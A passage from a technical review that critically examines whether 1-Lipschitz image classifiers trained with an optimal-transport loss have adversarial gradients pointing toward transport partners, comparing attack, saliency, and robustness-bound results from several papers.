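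Later constructions close the second gap. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe several kinds of convolution layer that are exactly 1-Lipschitz for any parameter values. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of these layers in a software library to make experiments on ImageNet practical, and *LipNeXt* (2026) scales 1-Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters. This work mainly aims at guaranteed robustness, for which the usual loss rewards a wide margin. Brau and colleagues note that attention, the central operation in transformers, isn't Lipschitz at all, and that no transformer has guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

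### Detecting eyeglasses

The most detailed attack results in the 2021 paper come from a two-class problem, as the theory requires. The networks had to decide whether a face from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, was wearing eyeglasses. The training and test sets each had 16,914 images, all 128 pixels wide, and 38% of the faces wore glasses.

Serrurier and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with three 1-Lipschitz networks that differ only in their loss. One used the hKR loss with a margin of 1 and λ = 50, another used only the margin penalty, and the third used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. They attacked 500 test images with perturbations of L2 length 2 and 5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading a length of 5 evenly over the image changes each value by about 6/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

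| Attack | L2 length | Adversarial training | Margin penalty | Cross-entropy | hKR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.04 | 97.20 | 94.51 | 96.07 |
| FGSM | 2 | 90.52 | 86.79 | 81.40 | 87.44 |
| PGD | 2 | 81.98 | 88.65 | 84.17 | 88.75 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 | 32.14 | 80.80 | 79.02 | 88.62 |
| FGSM | 5 | 82.96 | 37.70 | 43.90 | 64.01 |
| PGD | 5 | 61.35 | 34.90 | 48.02 | 69.79 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5 | 13.17 | 29.46 | 32.81 | 56.44 |

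The hKR network is two points less accurate than the adversarially trained network on unaltered images, but it is by far the most robust under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The three 1-Lipschitz networks have the same layers, so the loss must account for the differences between them. But we can explain the hKR network's advantage without transport paths. The margin penalty rewards higher scores only up to 1, while the transport terms continue to reward them beyond that, and in a 1-Lipschitz network a higher score means a greater distance to the boundary. A network trained for a margin of 1 could easily fail at a distance of 5, and a larger margin might have narrowed the gap in robustness.

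Serrurier and colleagues draw a second conclusion, this one about transport. They infer from the similar accuracy under all three attacks that the best attacks are the same and follow the gradient. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that all good attacks give the same accuracy at every length because no attack on an exact minimiser can beat a single gradient step.

We can check this by subtracting the lowest accuracy under the three attacks from the highest:

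| Network | Gap at length 2 | Gap at length 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 58.4 points | 69.8 points |
| Margin penalty | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 5.2 | 15.2 |
| hKR | 1.3 | 13.4 |

The prediction holds very well at length 2, since 1.3 points is about seven images out of 500. It doesn't at length 5, where the results of the three attacks differ more for the hKR network than for the one trained with only the margin penalty.

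Part of the gap at length 5 comes from the attacks. PGD repeats the gradient step and should do at least as well as a single step, but it left the hKR network with a higher accuracy than FGSM did. On the adversarially trained network, for about half of all images, PGD missed perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack found. PGD was clearly not working well, so its agreement with the other attacks is weak evidence, and the comparison between FGSM and Carlini-Wagner is more informative. At length 5, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the hKR network on 7.6 percentage points more of the images than FGSM did. On at least 7.6% of images, therefore, the single gradient step failed although another perturbation of the same length worked, so the gradient did not point to the nearest part of the boundary. The gradient probably stays nearly constant over short distances and changes direction over longer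 ones.

Even perfect agreement between attacks would be indirect evidence, because two attacks can succeed on the same share of images while changing them in different directions. Other functions with a slope of 1, such as a signed distance to the boundary, also make all good attacks agree.

The paper contains similar comparisons for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. Under DeepFool attacks, the hKR networks were more robust than those trained with cross-entropy or with the margin penalty at the same margin.

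### What the altered faces look like

Serrurier and colleagues also used DeepFool to push faces just across each network's decision boundary. The change is barely detectable for the adversarially trained network, and easier to see but hard to interpret for the networks trained with cross-entropy or the margin penalty. For the hKR network, faces without glasses gain a pattern around the eyes and at the top of the nose, and faces with glasses partly lose the glasses in the same places. Doubling the perturbation's length makes the change even clearer.

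This made the transport account attractive, and it counts against the idea that every attack exploits meaningless detail. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the other networks. The hKR network is the most robust, so its boundary tends to be further away and DeepFool has to make a larger change, which is easier to see and interpret. Showing perturbations of equal length for all the networks would separate these effects. The descriptions are also the researchers' own, and people who didn't know which network was which might have judged the pictures differently.

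The faces also fit the theory less well than they first seem to. In a finite set of photographs, a face without glasses is paired with a different person's face, so a cross-fade would usually change the hair and the background too. The perturbations instead concentrate on the eyes. The network may have learned something closer to a plan between the full populations of faces with and without glasses than to the pairing between individual training images. In those populations, a face could be paired with a near-copy wearing glasses. Alternatively, the network may have learned only which pixels reveal glasses, as any good detector must.

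In the 2022 paper, Serrurier and colleagues show similar pictures for open mouths, moustaches and hats. To make them, they extend the gradient step well beyond the boundary:

$$x' = x - t\, f(x)\, \nabla f(x).$$

If the theory holds exactly, $t=1$ reaches the boundary. The pictures of open and closed mouths use $t=10$, and those that add a moustache use 5, 10 and 20. A mouth appears to open or close, so the gradient contains information about the right part of the face. However, the nearest adversarial example is a much fainter version of the same change. The gradient also doesn't show how far along the line the partner is, so a step ten times the distance to the boundary could go past it.

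### The snowflake test

To illustrate their propositions, Serrurier and colleagues trained a small hKR network on points in the plane. The two classes lie on concentric Koch snowflakes, which are closed curves with smaller triangular bumps on larger ones. For random points $x in both classes, they drew the segment from $x$ to $x - f(x)\nabla f(x)$, and the segments ended on the learned boundary between the curves.

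The picture supports the result about the decision boundary, at least for a simple problem in two dimensions. The score must fall at close to the full rate along each segment, or the segments would stop short of the boundary. Serrurier and colleagues say that each segment also gives the direction of the point's partner, but they take this from the proposition. They don't compare the segments with a transport plan, which would have been easy to compute for points in a plane.

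Concentric curves also don't make it easy to tell the accounts apart, because for many points the direction to the nearest part of the other curve may be much the same as the direction to the partner. A network that computed the signed distance to the boundary would also pass the test. The point (4, 3) in the earlier four-point example would be a sharper test, because its nearest neighbour in the other class is directly below it and its partner is directly above.

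*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the propositions and the snowflakes again in nearly the same words, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Better saliency maps

Most of the 2022 paper concerns saliency maps, which ignore the gradient's sign. Reversing the sign at half of the pixels would completely change the direction of an attack but leave the map the same. Scores for saliency maps therefore cannot show that the gradient points towards a partner, though a map that highlighted irrelevant pixels would be evidence against a meaningful change of class.

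Serrurier and colleagues compare networks mainly on fidelity and stability. For fidelity, they replace random sets of image regions with noise or zeros and correlate each set's total saliency with the drop in the network's score. For stability, they add small random changes to the image and check whether the pixels keep their saliency ranking. The table gives instability, which is one minus the rank correlation, so lower is better. The fidelity scores are for replacement with noise.

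| Dataset | Fidelity, hKR | Fidelity, unconstrained | Instability, hKR | Instability, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The transport-trained networks do better in every row, and their plain saliency maps have higher fidelity than any of the five explanation methods achieved on the unconstrained networks. But the difference in fidelity is tiny on cats and dogs.

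Both scores mainly reward a gradient that stays nearly constant as the image changes. A linear classifier with random weights has learned nothing about the classes or the transport between them, but its gradient is the same at every image, so its instability is zero. Its fidelity is also perfect if we multiply the gradient by the pixel values, another common explanation method, and replace regions with zeros. The scores therefore confirm that hKR networks have smoother and more reliable gradients, which matters a great deal for explaining their decisions, but the scores don't test whether those gradients are related to transport.

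Serrurier and colleagues also claim that plain saliency maps of hKR networks are equivalent to SmoothGrad, which would make averaging over noisy copies of the input unnecessary. The distance between the two maps is 450 times smaller than for the unconstrained network on CelebA and about nine times smaller on FashionMNIST, but only 14% smaller on ImageNet. The ImageNet fidelity scores are also hard to reconcile with equivalence, since the plain map scores 0.240 and SmoothGrad 0.001 on the same hKR network.

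Results on other metrics are mixed. Serrurier and colleagues rank six explanation methods, including saliency maps, using deletion and restoration tests like those of Muzellec and colleagues. They say that saliency maps usually rank better on hKR networks than on unconstrained ones. With zeros as the replacement value, saliency maps rank better on the hKR network in two of the four comparisons, tie in one, and rank worse in the other. They suspect that the choice of replacement value biases these tests. They also measure a map's complexity by its JPEG file size. On CelebA, the files are 9.5 kB for the hKR network and 16.8 kB for the unconstrained one, while on FashionMNIST the sizes are almost equal.

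Another experiment used BlockMNIST, in which each image contains a digit and a meaningless block, so we know which pixels should not matter. Among the top 20% of pixels in the saliency map, 47.5% fell in the meaningless block for an ordinary network and 16.8% for the hKR network. The figure was 16.7% for an adversarially trained network from an earlier study, which did slightly better than the hKR network on larger sets of top pixels. The improvement over ordinary networks is large, but these results don't suggest that a transport loss is needed to achieve it.

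In all these comparisons, the hKR networks differ from the unconstrained ones in their loss, Lipschitz constraint, activation functions and pooling. On ImageNet, the unconstrained network is a standard ResNet-50, and Muzellec and colleagues found that the layers that shrink the image in this architecture add speckle to the gradient. A 1-Lipschitz network with identical layers and a different loss, like those in the eyeglasses test, would have shown how much the transport terms contribute.

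### Human attention and ImageNet

Serrurier and colleagues' most surprising result comes from ClickMe, a dataset that records which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs people consider important for recognising the object. They compute the rank correlation between a network's saliency map and the human map, then divide it by the correlation between different people's maps. A score of 1 means the network's map matches the human map as closely as people's maps match each other.

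| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 85.2% | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| hKR | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| hKR, twice as many parameters | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The hKR networks agree with people more than any of the over 100 other networks in the comparison, including one trained directly on human maps. Adversarial training brings no improvement, but the adversarially trained network is only 1.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one, which suggests that the training was mild. A more robust network might score differently.

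The high agreement with people shows that the gradient of an hKR network is concentrated on pixels that people find relevant, which is strong evidence against describing it as noise. It isn't evidence that the gradient follows the optimal pairing. If the gradient pointed from one photograph to a partner with a different background, the saliency map would highlight much of the background, while people mostly select parts of the object. A smoother map also probably matches a smooth human map better, whatever made it smoother.

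Serrurier and colleagues report 75% accuracy for the unconstrained ResNet-50 in their main comparison. The hKR networks are 5 to 8 points less accurate and take three to six times as long to train. Serrurier and colleagues describe the results on smaller problems as comparable to those of ordinary networks. This is true for FashionMNIST and nearly true for cats and dogs, where the hKR network reaches 96% and the ordinary one 98%. It is more doubtful for CelebA, where a single network had to predict 22 attributes. The hKR version recognised 80% of the faces with eyeglasses and 89% of those without, compared with 96% and nearly 100% for the unconstrained version.

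Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet required changing the loss. The 2021 version has one score per class, and with 1,000 classes, a batch of training images may contain few or no examples of a given class. The new version gives more weight to the wrong classes with the highest current scores. On FashionMNIST, this change raised accuracy from 72.2% to 88.6% but reduced robustness.

The change also weakens the link with the theory. The duality theorem requires the transport terms to compare averages over two fixed distributions, but the weights now depend on the network's own scores. On ImageNet, λ is 500, so whenever an image is inside the margin, the penalty acts on the score of the correct class 500 times as strongly as the transport term does. The margin is only 0.05, and Serrurier and colleagues don't rescale these images to values between 0 and 1. If the values keep their usual range of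 0 to 255, a distance of 0.05 is one twentieth of the smallest brightness step in a single colour value.

Following the gradient on ImageNet does not produce convincing pictures of another class. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a transport plan for every pair among 1,000 classes may be too hard to define. Alternatively, the network's gradients may not follow any such plan. The saliency maps are good but the counterfactuals are poor, which suggests that finding the relevant parts of an image is easier than finding how to change them.

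### Why use transport pairs as counterfactuals?

The idea comes from research on fairness. Suppose we want to know whether a program that screens job applications would have treated a particular man differently if he had been a woman. Changing only the entry for sex may produce an unrealistic applicant, such as a woman with the height and weight of a large man. In *FlipTest* (2019), Black, Yeom and Fredrikson proposed pairing men with women by optimal transport and using each person's partner as the counterfactual.

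De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, give two reasons for this choice. Partners tend to be similar, because the plan minimises the total distance, and they are realistic, because the plan has to end at the actual distribution of the other group. They object that the most common alternative, making the smallest change that alters the decision, often produces unrealistic cases. This smallest change is also how we defined an adversarial perturbation.

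This objection applies to attacks on hKR networks too. Only the partner itself has to be realistic, not the cross-fade at the boundary.

A causal counterfactual requires more than either, because it needs a model of how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved factors. We then change one variable, keep the unobserved factors fixed and recompute the rest. De Lara and colleagues show that optimal transport with a squared-distance cost gives the same counterfactuals for some causal models. These include linear additive models, in which every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an unobserved term.

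The hKR loss uses plain distance instead. Suppose that changing the class lowers a value by 6, so 1 becomes −5 and 5 becomes −1. With squared distances, this pairing totals 36 + 36 = 72, while pairing 1 with −1 and 5 with −5 totals 4 + 100 = 104, so transport gives the causal answer. With plain distances, both pairings total 12, as in the earlier example with these points. Transport could therefore pair a point with the wrong partner, although both partners lie in the same direction.

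The direction is also right in higher dimensions if changing the class adds the same vector $v$ to every input. The averages of the two classes then differ by $v$, so no transport plan can have an average distance below $\|v\|$, and a plan reaches this minimum only if it moves every input in the direction of $v$. If the margin term leaves the original plan optimal, the gradient of an exact hKR minimiser also lies along $v$. Most pairs of image classes, such as whales and turtles, do not differ by anything close to a fixed vector.

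Transport ends at the images observed in the other class, so these must also have the same distribution as the images that the causal change would produce. For example, if people who wear glasses in CelebA are older on average than those who don't, a transport plan from the group without glasses to the group with them has to make some faces look older, even though putting on glasses does not change a person's age. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) treats counterfactual reasoning as a choice between transport maps, and also states that full counterfactual inference requires a structural causal model.

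## How long and in which direction the shortest attack runs

The transport account predicts both the direction and the length of the shortest attack. For an exact minimiser of the hKR loss, the shortest attack on an image points along the line to the image's partner. If the classifier labels both partners correctly, the lengths of the shortest attacks on them add to the distance between them, because the score falls by exactly that distance from one to the other. A flaw in the decision boundary would instead allow a much shorter attack in an unrelated direction.

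### Three classifiers for the same data

Suppose each input has three values, the third of which is always zero. Within each class, the first two vary independently and follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The first averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The classes differ more in the first value, but the second varies much less within each class.

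Shifting every point by (−2, −0.2, 0), a distance of 2.01, moves the positive class onto the negative one. No plan can have a lower average distance, because the class averages are that far apart. The pure dual score therefore rises in the direction (1, 0.1, 0), and its boundary lies halfway between the averages. This classifier relies almost entirely on the first value, for which the classes overlap, so it is only about 84% accurate.

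The most accurate classifier weights each value by the difference between the classes divided by the variance. Its first two weights are in the ratio 1 to 1,000, and it almost never errs. The third value is always zero, so we can give it a weight of 5,000 without changing any labels. Training would not correct this weight, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

All three classifiers have flat boundaries, so the distance from an input to the boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the list of weights. For the positive class average, this gives 101/1,000 for the most accurate classifier and 101/5,099 once we add the leftover weight:

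| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Shortest attack on (1, 0.1, 0) | Length | Angle to transport direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 1, 0.1, 0 | 84% | (−1, −0.1, 0) | 1.005 | 0° |
| Most accurate | 1, 1,000, 0 | almost 100% | (−0.0001, −0.101, 0) | 0.101 | 84° |
| With leftover weight | 1, 1,000, 5,000 | almost 100% | (−0.000004, −0.004, −0.019) | 0.020 | 89° |

The attack on the transport classifier moves the input halfway to its partner. The attack on the most accurate classifier removes real evidence about the class, but a change of only 0.1 is enough to erase that evidence. The leftover weight allows an attack that changes almost only a value unrelated to the class, which is the kind of flaw the local account describes.

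An attack nearly perpendicular to the transport direction may exploit either a meaningless flaw or a feature that predicts the class almost perfectly, and the angle hardly helps to tell which. A large angle is therefore evidence against the transport account, but it doesn't establish the local-noise account.

The transport classifier differs from the most accurate one because the noise is unequal. If the first two values had the same standard deviation, the most accurate classifier would weight them by the class difference alone, and the shortest attack on it would follow the transport direction. With equal noise in every direction, that classifier is also the best one under L2 attack, as it was for the two bell-shaped clouds. Pydi and Jog (2019) prove in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that this holds until the attack budget reaches half the distance between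 the class averages.

The margin penalty in the hKR loss also changes the example when the margin is 0.05 and λ is large enough, because the penalty for misclassified points outweighs the gain from the first value. The relaxed plan then pairs most positive points with negative ones almost directly across from them, about 0.2 away along the second value. The gradient also points along the second value, and the shortest attack on most points is at most about 0.15 long. Such an attack both erases a fragile feature and follows a transport ray, so the two descriptions are compatible.

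An exact minimiser of the transport loss, however, cannot have the leftover weight. The gradient already has its maximum length of 1 along the ray, and every ray in this example lies in the plane where the third value is zero, so any slope in the third direction would make the gradient longer than 1. This is an advantage of the transport loss in theory, although an ordinary penalty on large weights would also shrink the leftover weight.

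### How far apart the classes are

For photographs, we don't know the distributions, but we can measure the distances between images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. The distances are in the L∞ norm, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

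| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

A few images were exceptions. SVHN contained a duplicated image with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. The figure of 0.094 leaves out three of SVHN's 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

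In every row, the closest pair is at least three times the usual budget apart. Yang and colleagues prove that if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every input correctly and resists all attacks up to size $r$. For two classes, it uses the score

$$f(x) = \frac{\operatorname{dist}(x, X_-) - \operatorname{dist}(x, X_+)}{2r},$$

where each distance runs from $x$ to the nearest member of the class. A positive input starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the other. An attack of size less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so the input's own class is still the nearer one. The proof needs no transport plan, and the boundary depends only on the nearest members of each class.

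For the CIFAR-10 training images, this construction keeps the boundary at least 27/255 away from every image. Yang and colleagues found that attacks within the usual budget of 8/255 reduced an ordinary network's test accuracy from 93.8% to 0.00%. The network's boundary is therefore far closer to the images than it needs to be, given the gaps between the classes.

Distances between sampled images can be misleading in high dimensions, so a wide gap between classes does not prove that the boundary is flawed. In the earlier example of two bell-shaped clouds, a move of 2 units defeats the best possible classifier on about half of all inputs. Yet two points from opposite clouds are typically about 78 units apart, because their noise differs in thousands of directions. Even a large sample from these clouds would have a wide gap between the classes, and a classifier built around the sampled points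 could resist attacks on them but would still be vulnerable to attacks on new points.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions, while they measured finite datasets. They argue that close pairs are at least too rare to appear in the test sets, so they still expect that a classifier can be both accurate and robust there. This argument is incomplete, because a test set of cloud points would have no close pairs either, yet nobody could build a classifier that resists attacks on those points without seeing them first. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises the related problem that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other images in its own class. A classifier that compares distances to the training images would then mislabel it.

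The results of adversarial training fit this concern. On CIFAR-10, a network that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially kept about 93% accuracy on attacked training images but only 43.5% on attacked test images. The robust boundary it had learned around the training images didn't carry over to new ones. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, and report that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, raised their best accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. People's ability to recognise the altered images also suggests that robust classification of photographs is possible, though the distances between images don't prove it.

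### The least error any classifier can have

If an image $x$ from one class and an image $z$ from the other are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, an attacker who can move each image by up to $\varepsilon$ can turn both into the image halfway between them. A classifier must give that image a single label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use this idea to find the least error any classifier can have under attack.

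They solve an optimal transport problem with an unusual cost. Moving $x$ to $z$ costs 1 if the two are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and nothing otherwise:

$$c_\varepsilon(x,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|x-z\| > 2\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Take any plan $\pi$ that pairs the two classes. The share of pairs close enough to meet is $1-\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_\varepsilon]$, and the classifier errs on at least one image in each of these pairs. If the classes are equally common, the error under attack is therefore at least half this share. The cheapest plan gives the strongest bound. If $D_\varepsilon$ is the cost of that plan, then

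$$\text{error under attack} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,(1 - D_\varepsilon).$$

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches this bound exactly, so no better bound exists. Pydi and Jog give a simpler proof.

The four points used earlier, with the positive class at 1 and 5 and the negative class at −1 and −5, illustrate the bound. With ε = 1, only 1 and −1 are close enough for an attacker to move them to the same place. The best transport plan pairs them at cost 0 and pairs 5 with −5 at cost 1, so $D_\varepsilon = 1/2$ and the least error is 1/4. A classifier that labels points at or above 0 positive achieves this error, because the attacker can change only the predicted label of −1, by moving it to 0.

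With ε = 3, the best plan instead pairs 1 with −5 and 5 with −1. The points in each pair are exactly 6 apart, so they can meet, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The ordinary transport problem, which uses plain distance, does not distinguish between the two pairings, because both have an average distance of 6.

The phrase "optimal transport" can therefore refer to two different ideas about attacks. Serrurier and colleagues describe the shortest attack on one particular classifier, and their transport plan minimises distance. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also describes the optimal attack as an optimal transport plan, but that attack targets every possible classifier at once and the plan depends only on whether two images can be made to meet, so support for one idea doesn't necessarily support the other.

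The Wasserstein-1 distance does give a bound, but a weaker one. The new cost never exceeds $\|x-z\|/2\varepsilon$, so Pydi and Jog obtain

$$\text{error under attack} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{W_1}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

On the four points, $W_1$ is 6. At ε = 3 this bound is zero, although the true least error is one half. The average distance between partners can fail to show that an attacker can make every pair meet.

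For two Gaussian classes with the same noise, Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the least error exactly. The attacker moves the class averages towards each other, choosing the shift that makes the classes hardest to separate given the noise. These are the error rates in the three-value example under L2 attack:

| Budget | Transport classifier | Most accurate classifier | Least possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
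| 0 | 15.6% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.05 | 16.9% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 46.0% | 16.1% |
| 0.2 | 20.9% | almost 100% | 20.4% |

At a budget of 0.05, the second value is still reliable, and the transport classifier makes many avoidable errors. At 0.1, the attacker can erase the difference in the second value, leaving only the noisy first one. The transport classifier is then close to the best possible, while the classifier that was best without an attacker does little better than guessing. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that such fragile features come from a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the noise in the data. If the attacker's limit in each direction were proportional to the noise there, the same classifier would be best at every budget.

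### What the bounds say about photographs

Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the bound on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Under L∞ attack, the bound was zero except at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey.

Under L2 attack, they found that the gap between the bound and the error of adversarially trained networks widened as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped working beyond a budget of 1.5, although reducing the best possible classifier to guessing would take a much larger budget. They attribute the failure to the large share of images that an attack of this size brings close to the boundary.

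Pydi and Jog compared cats with dogs in CIFAR-10. Their lower bound on any classifier's error under attack was zero for L∞ budgets up to 40/255, five times the usual one, and for an L2 budget of 3. At these budgets, an attacker can't turn a cat photograph and a dog photograph from the dataset into the same picture, so such pairs can't explain an ordinary network's errors under attack.

A bound of zero on sampled images, like a wide gap between them, may not hold for the full distributions. For the two 3,072-dimensional clouds at a budget of 2, the bound would be zero on a sample, although no classifier can do better than guessing on the full distributions. Pydi and Jog recognise that the true bound may be higher. They surround each image with Gaussian noise to fill the space between images, then compute a bound for the noisy classes. For cats and dogs at an L2 budget of 3, this raises the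 minimum error from zero to 25%.

However, this result depends on very heavy noise, with a standard deviation in every colour value equal to half the average L2 distance between images from the two classes. By Pydi and Jog's formula for two Gaussians, the lowest possible error for a pair of images at the average distance would be about 16% even without an attack. If all pairs were that far apart, a 25% error at a budget of 3 would imply a standard deviation of about 9, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. The original photographs would be invisible under this noise, so we can learn little about cats and dogs from the 25% bound.

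### Pointing towards a class without reaching it

We can also use the zero bounds to work out how far an attack can move an image towards another class. If the bound for cats and dogs is zero at an L2 budget of 3, no cat in the sample lies within 6 units of any dog. An attack with an L∞ size of 0.031 has an L2 length of at most 1.72 on a CIFAR-10 image. Even if it moved a cat straight towards the nearest dog, it would cover less than 30% of the distance. In the L∞ norm, an attack of 8/255 on a training image leaves it at least 46/255 away from every training image of another class.

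Such an attack can point towards the other class but can't reach it. This counts against describing a small perturbation as a change of one class into another, but not against the transport account, because attacks on an ideal transport-trained network also stop at the decision boundary before they reach the partner.

Attack length is a stricter test. For an exact minimiser trained on this sample of cats and dogs, the shortest attacks on a correctly labelled cat and on whichever dog the transport plan pairs with it must total more than 6 units. For an ordinary network that fails on every image at an L∞ budget of 0.031, the two attacks total at most 3.44 units. The ordinary network's boundary is much too close to the images for its shortest attacks to match those of a transport potential.

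This comparison applies to the transport plan between the sampled images. If the network had instead learned a plan between the full populations of cats and dogs, paired images could be closer together and the attacks shorter. An attack length below 3 would therefore show that the network hadn't learned the exact pairing of its training images, but it wouldn't rule out transport between the populations.

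### Many short attacks on the same image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined whether attacks work only in a narrow set of directions, as they would if ordinary networks had just a few isolated flaws. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 100 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. They also measured the distance to the decision boundary in random mixtures of these directions.

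The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and most of the growth came in the first few. The boundary was usually close in the mixtures too, but sometimes it was much further away. The perturbations became noticeable only after the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, but at around the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument against small pockets and weakens the version of the local account in which each attack exploits a tiny dent near one image. It doesn't weaken the broader claim that ordinary networks respond to meaningless patterns, because a network can have many directions like the one with the leftover weight. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available,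 so the boundary may still be far away in most of the others.

The boundaries between classes must curve to produce these results. If a boundary were flat, the shortest attack would meet it at a right angle, and a move perpendicular to that attack would never reach it. With ten classes, nine flat boundaries would separate the image's class from the others, so at most nine attacks could be perpendicular to one another. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries curve more in the directions of the attacks than in random directions, and that adversarial training makes them flatter.

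Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong labels the perturbations produced. Adversarial training made these labels more varied for eight of the ten original classes, with birds and ships as the exceptions. They take this to mean that closeness in image space matches similarity in meaning less well after adversarial training. But the measure they report is the variety of the labels, and a more varied set of nearby classes could still consist mostly of similar ones.

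The number of directions matters most for the transport account. The squared cosines between a fixed line and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most four of the 50 perpendicular attacks on an image can come within 60 degrees of the line to any particular partner. Each of the others also changes the label with a small perturbation, but less than half of its length is in the direction of that partner.

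## Whether trained networks follow the true transport map

We can measure the angle between an attack and the line to an image's partner only if we know the partner, and nobody knows the true transport plan between two classes of photographs. Korotin and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing pairs of distributions whose optimal plan they could calculate exactly. They wanted to check the Wasserstein GAN, a popular type of image generator. A second network, the critic, learns a Kantorovich potential between generated and real images during training, and the critic's gradient determines how the generator changes its images. These generators work well, but that doesn't prove that the critic's gradient follows the optimal plan.

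### A benchmark with a known answer

Korotin and colleagues work backwards. They start with a 1-Lipschitz function and then create distributions for which it is an optimal score:

$$u(x) = \min_n \big(\|x-a_n\| + b_n\big).$$

Each term is a funnel with slope 1 that reaches its lowest height, $b_n$, at $a_n$. At almost every $x$, one funnel is lower than the others, and $u$ falls with slope 1 along the straight line to that funnel's centre. For example, on a line with funnels at 0 (height 0) and 10 (height 1), the point 4 moves towards 0 and the point 7 towards 10.

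Moving every point in the starting distribution some distance down its line creates the second distribution. By an earlier result on transport rays, these moves form an optimal plan. If the starting distribution has a density and every point moves, all optimal scores have the same gradient at almost every starting point, so only one gradient is correct there.

One set of pairs has points in 2 to 128 dimensions, with 4 to 256 funnels. More funnels make the transport direction change more often. The other set has pictures from generators trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with 1 or 16 funnels. Each funnel's centre in this set is an image of random pixel values, so moving a picture towards it blends the picture with noise. The methods had to learn the transport from the blended pictures back to the originals.

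Korotin and colleagues tested ten ways of training a network to solve the dual problem, along with an exact solver that finds the optimal pairing between 4,096 samples from each distribution. They scored each method by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the true gradient.

### Direction is easier to learn than distance

These are results for four of the methods on the image pairs with 16 funnels. The gradient penalty discourages gradients whose length differs from 1.

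| Method | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Estimated distance (true value 18.8) | Cosine, CelebA | Estimated distance (true value 29.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.92 | 36.2 | 0.92 | 64.4 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.35 | 13.3 | 0.42 | 78.8 |
| Map and score learned together | 0.91 | 23.5 | 0.92 | 41.2 |
| Exact pairing of samples | 0.55 | 25.3 | 0.25 | 53.5 |

Korotin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance, but that many give a useful approximation of the gradient. Both can be true because a score can be too steep while its gradient still points in the right direction. On CIFAR-10, the reported errors imply that the gradient-penalty network's gradients were about twice as long as they should have been, and its distance estimate was also about twice the true value. An attacker could use such a gradient to choose a direction,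 but the score would overstate the distance to the decision boundary.

A 1-Lipschitz score can't overestimate the distance, apart from sampling error. The spectral normalisation result on CelebA therefore shows that the network was far from 1-Lipschitz, even though the normalisation is meant to limit its slope. The reported errors imply a typical gradient length of 5.7. Normalising a convolution's filter isn't enough to make the layer 1-Lipschitz, as we saw with the layers of transport-trained networks.

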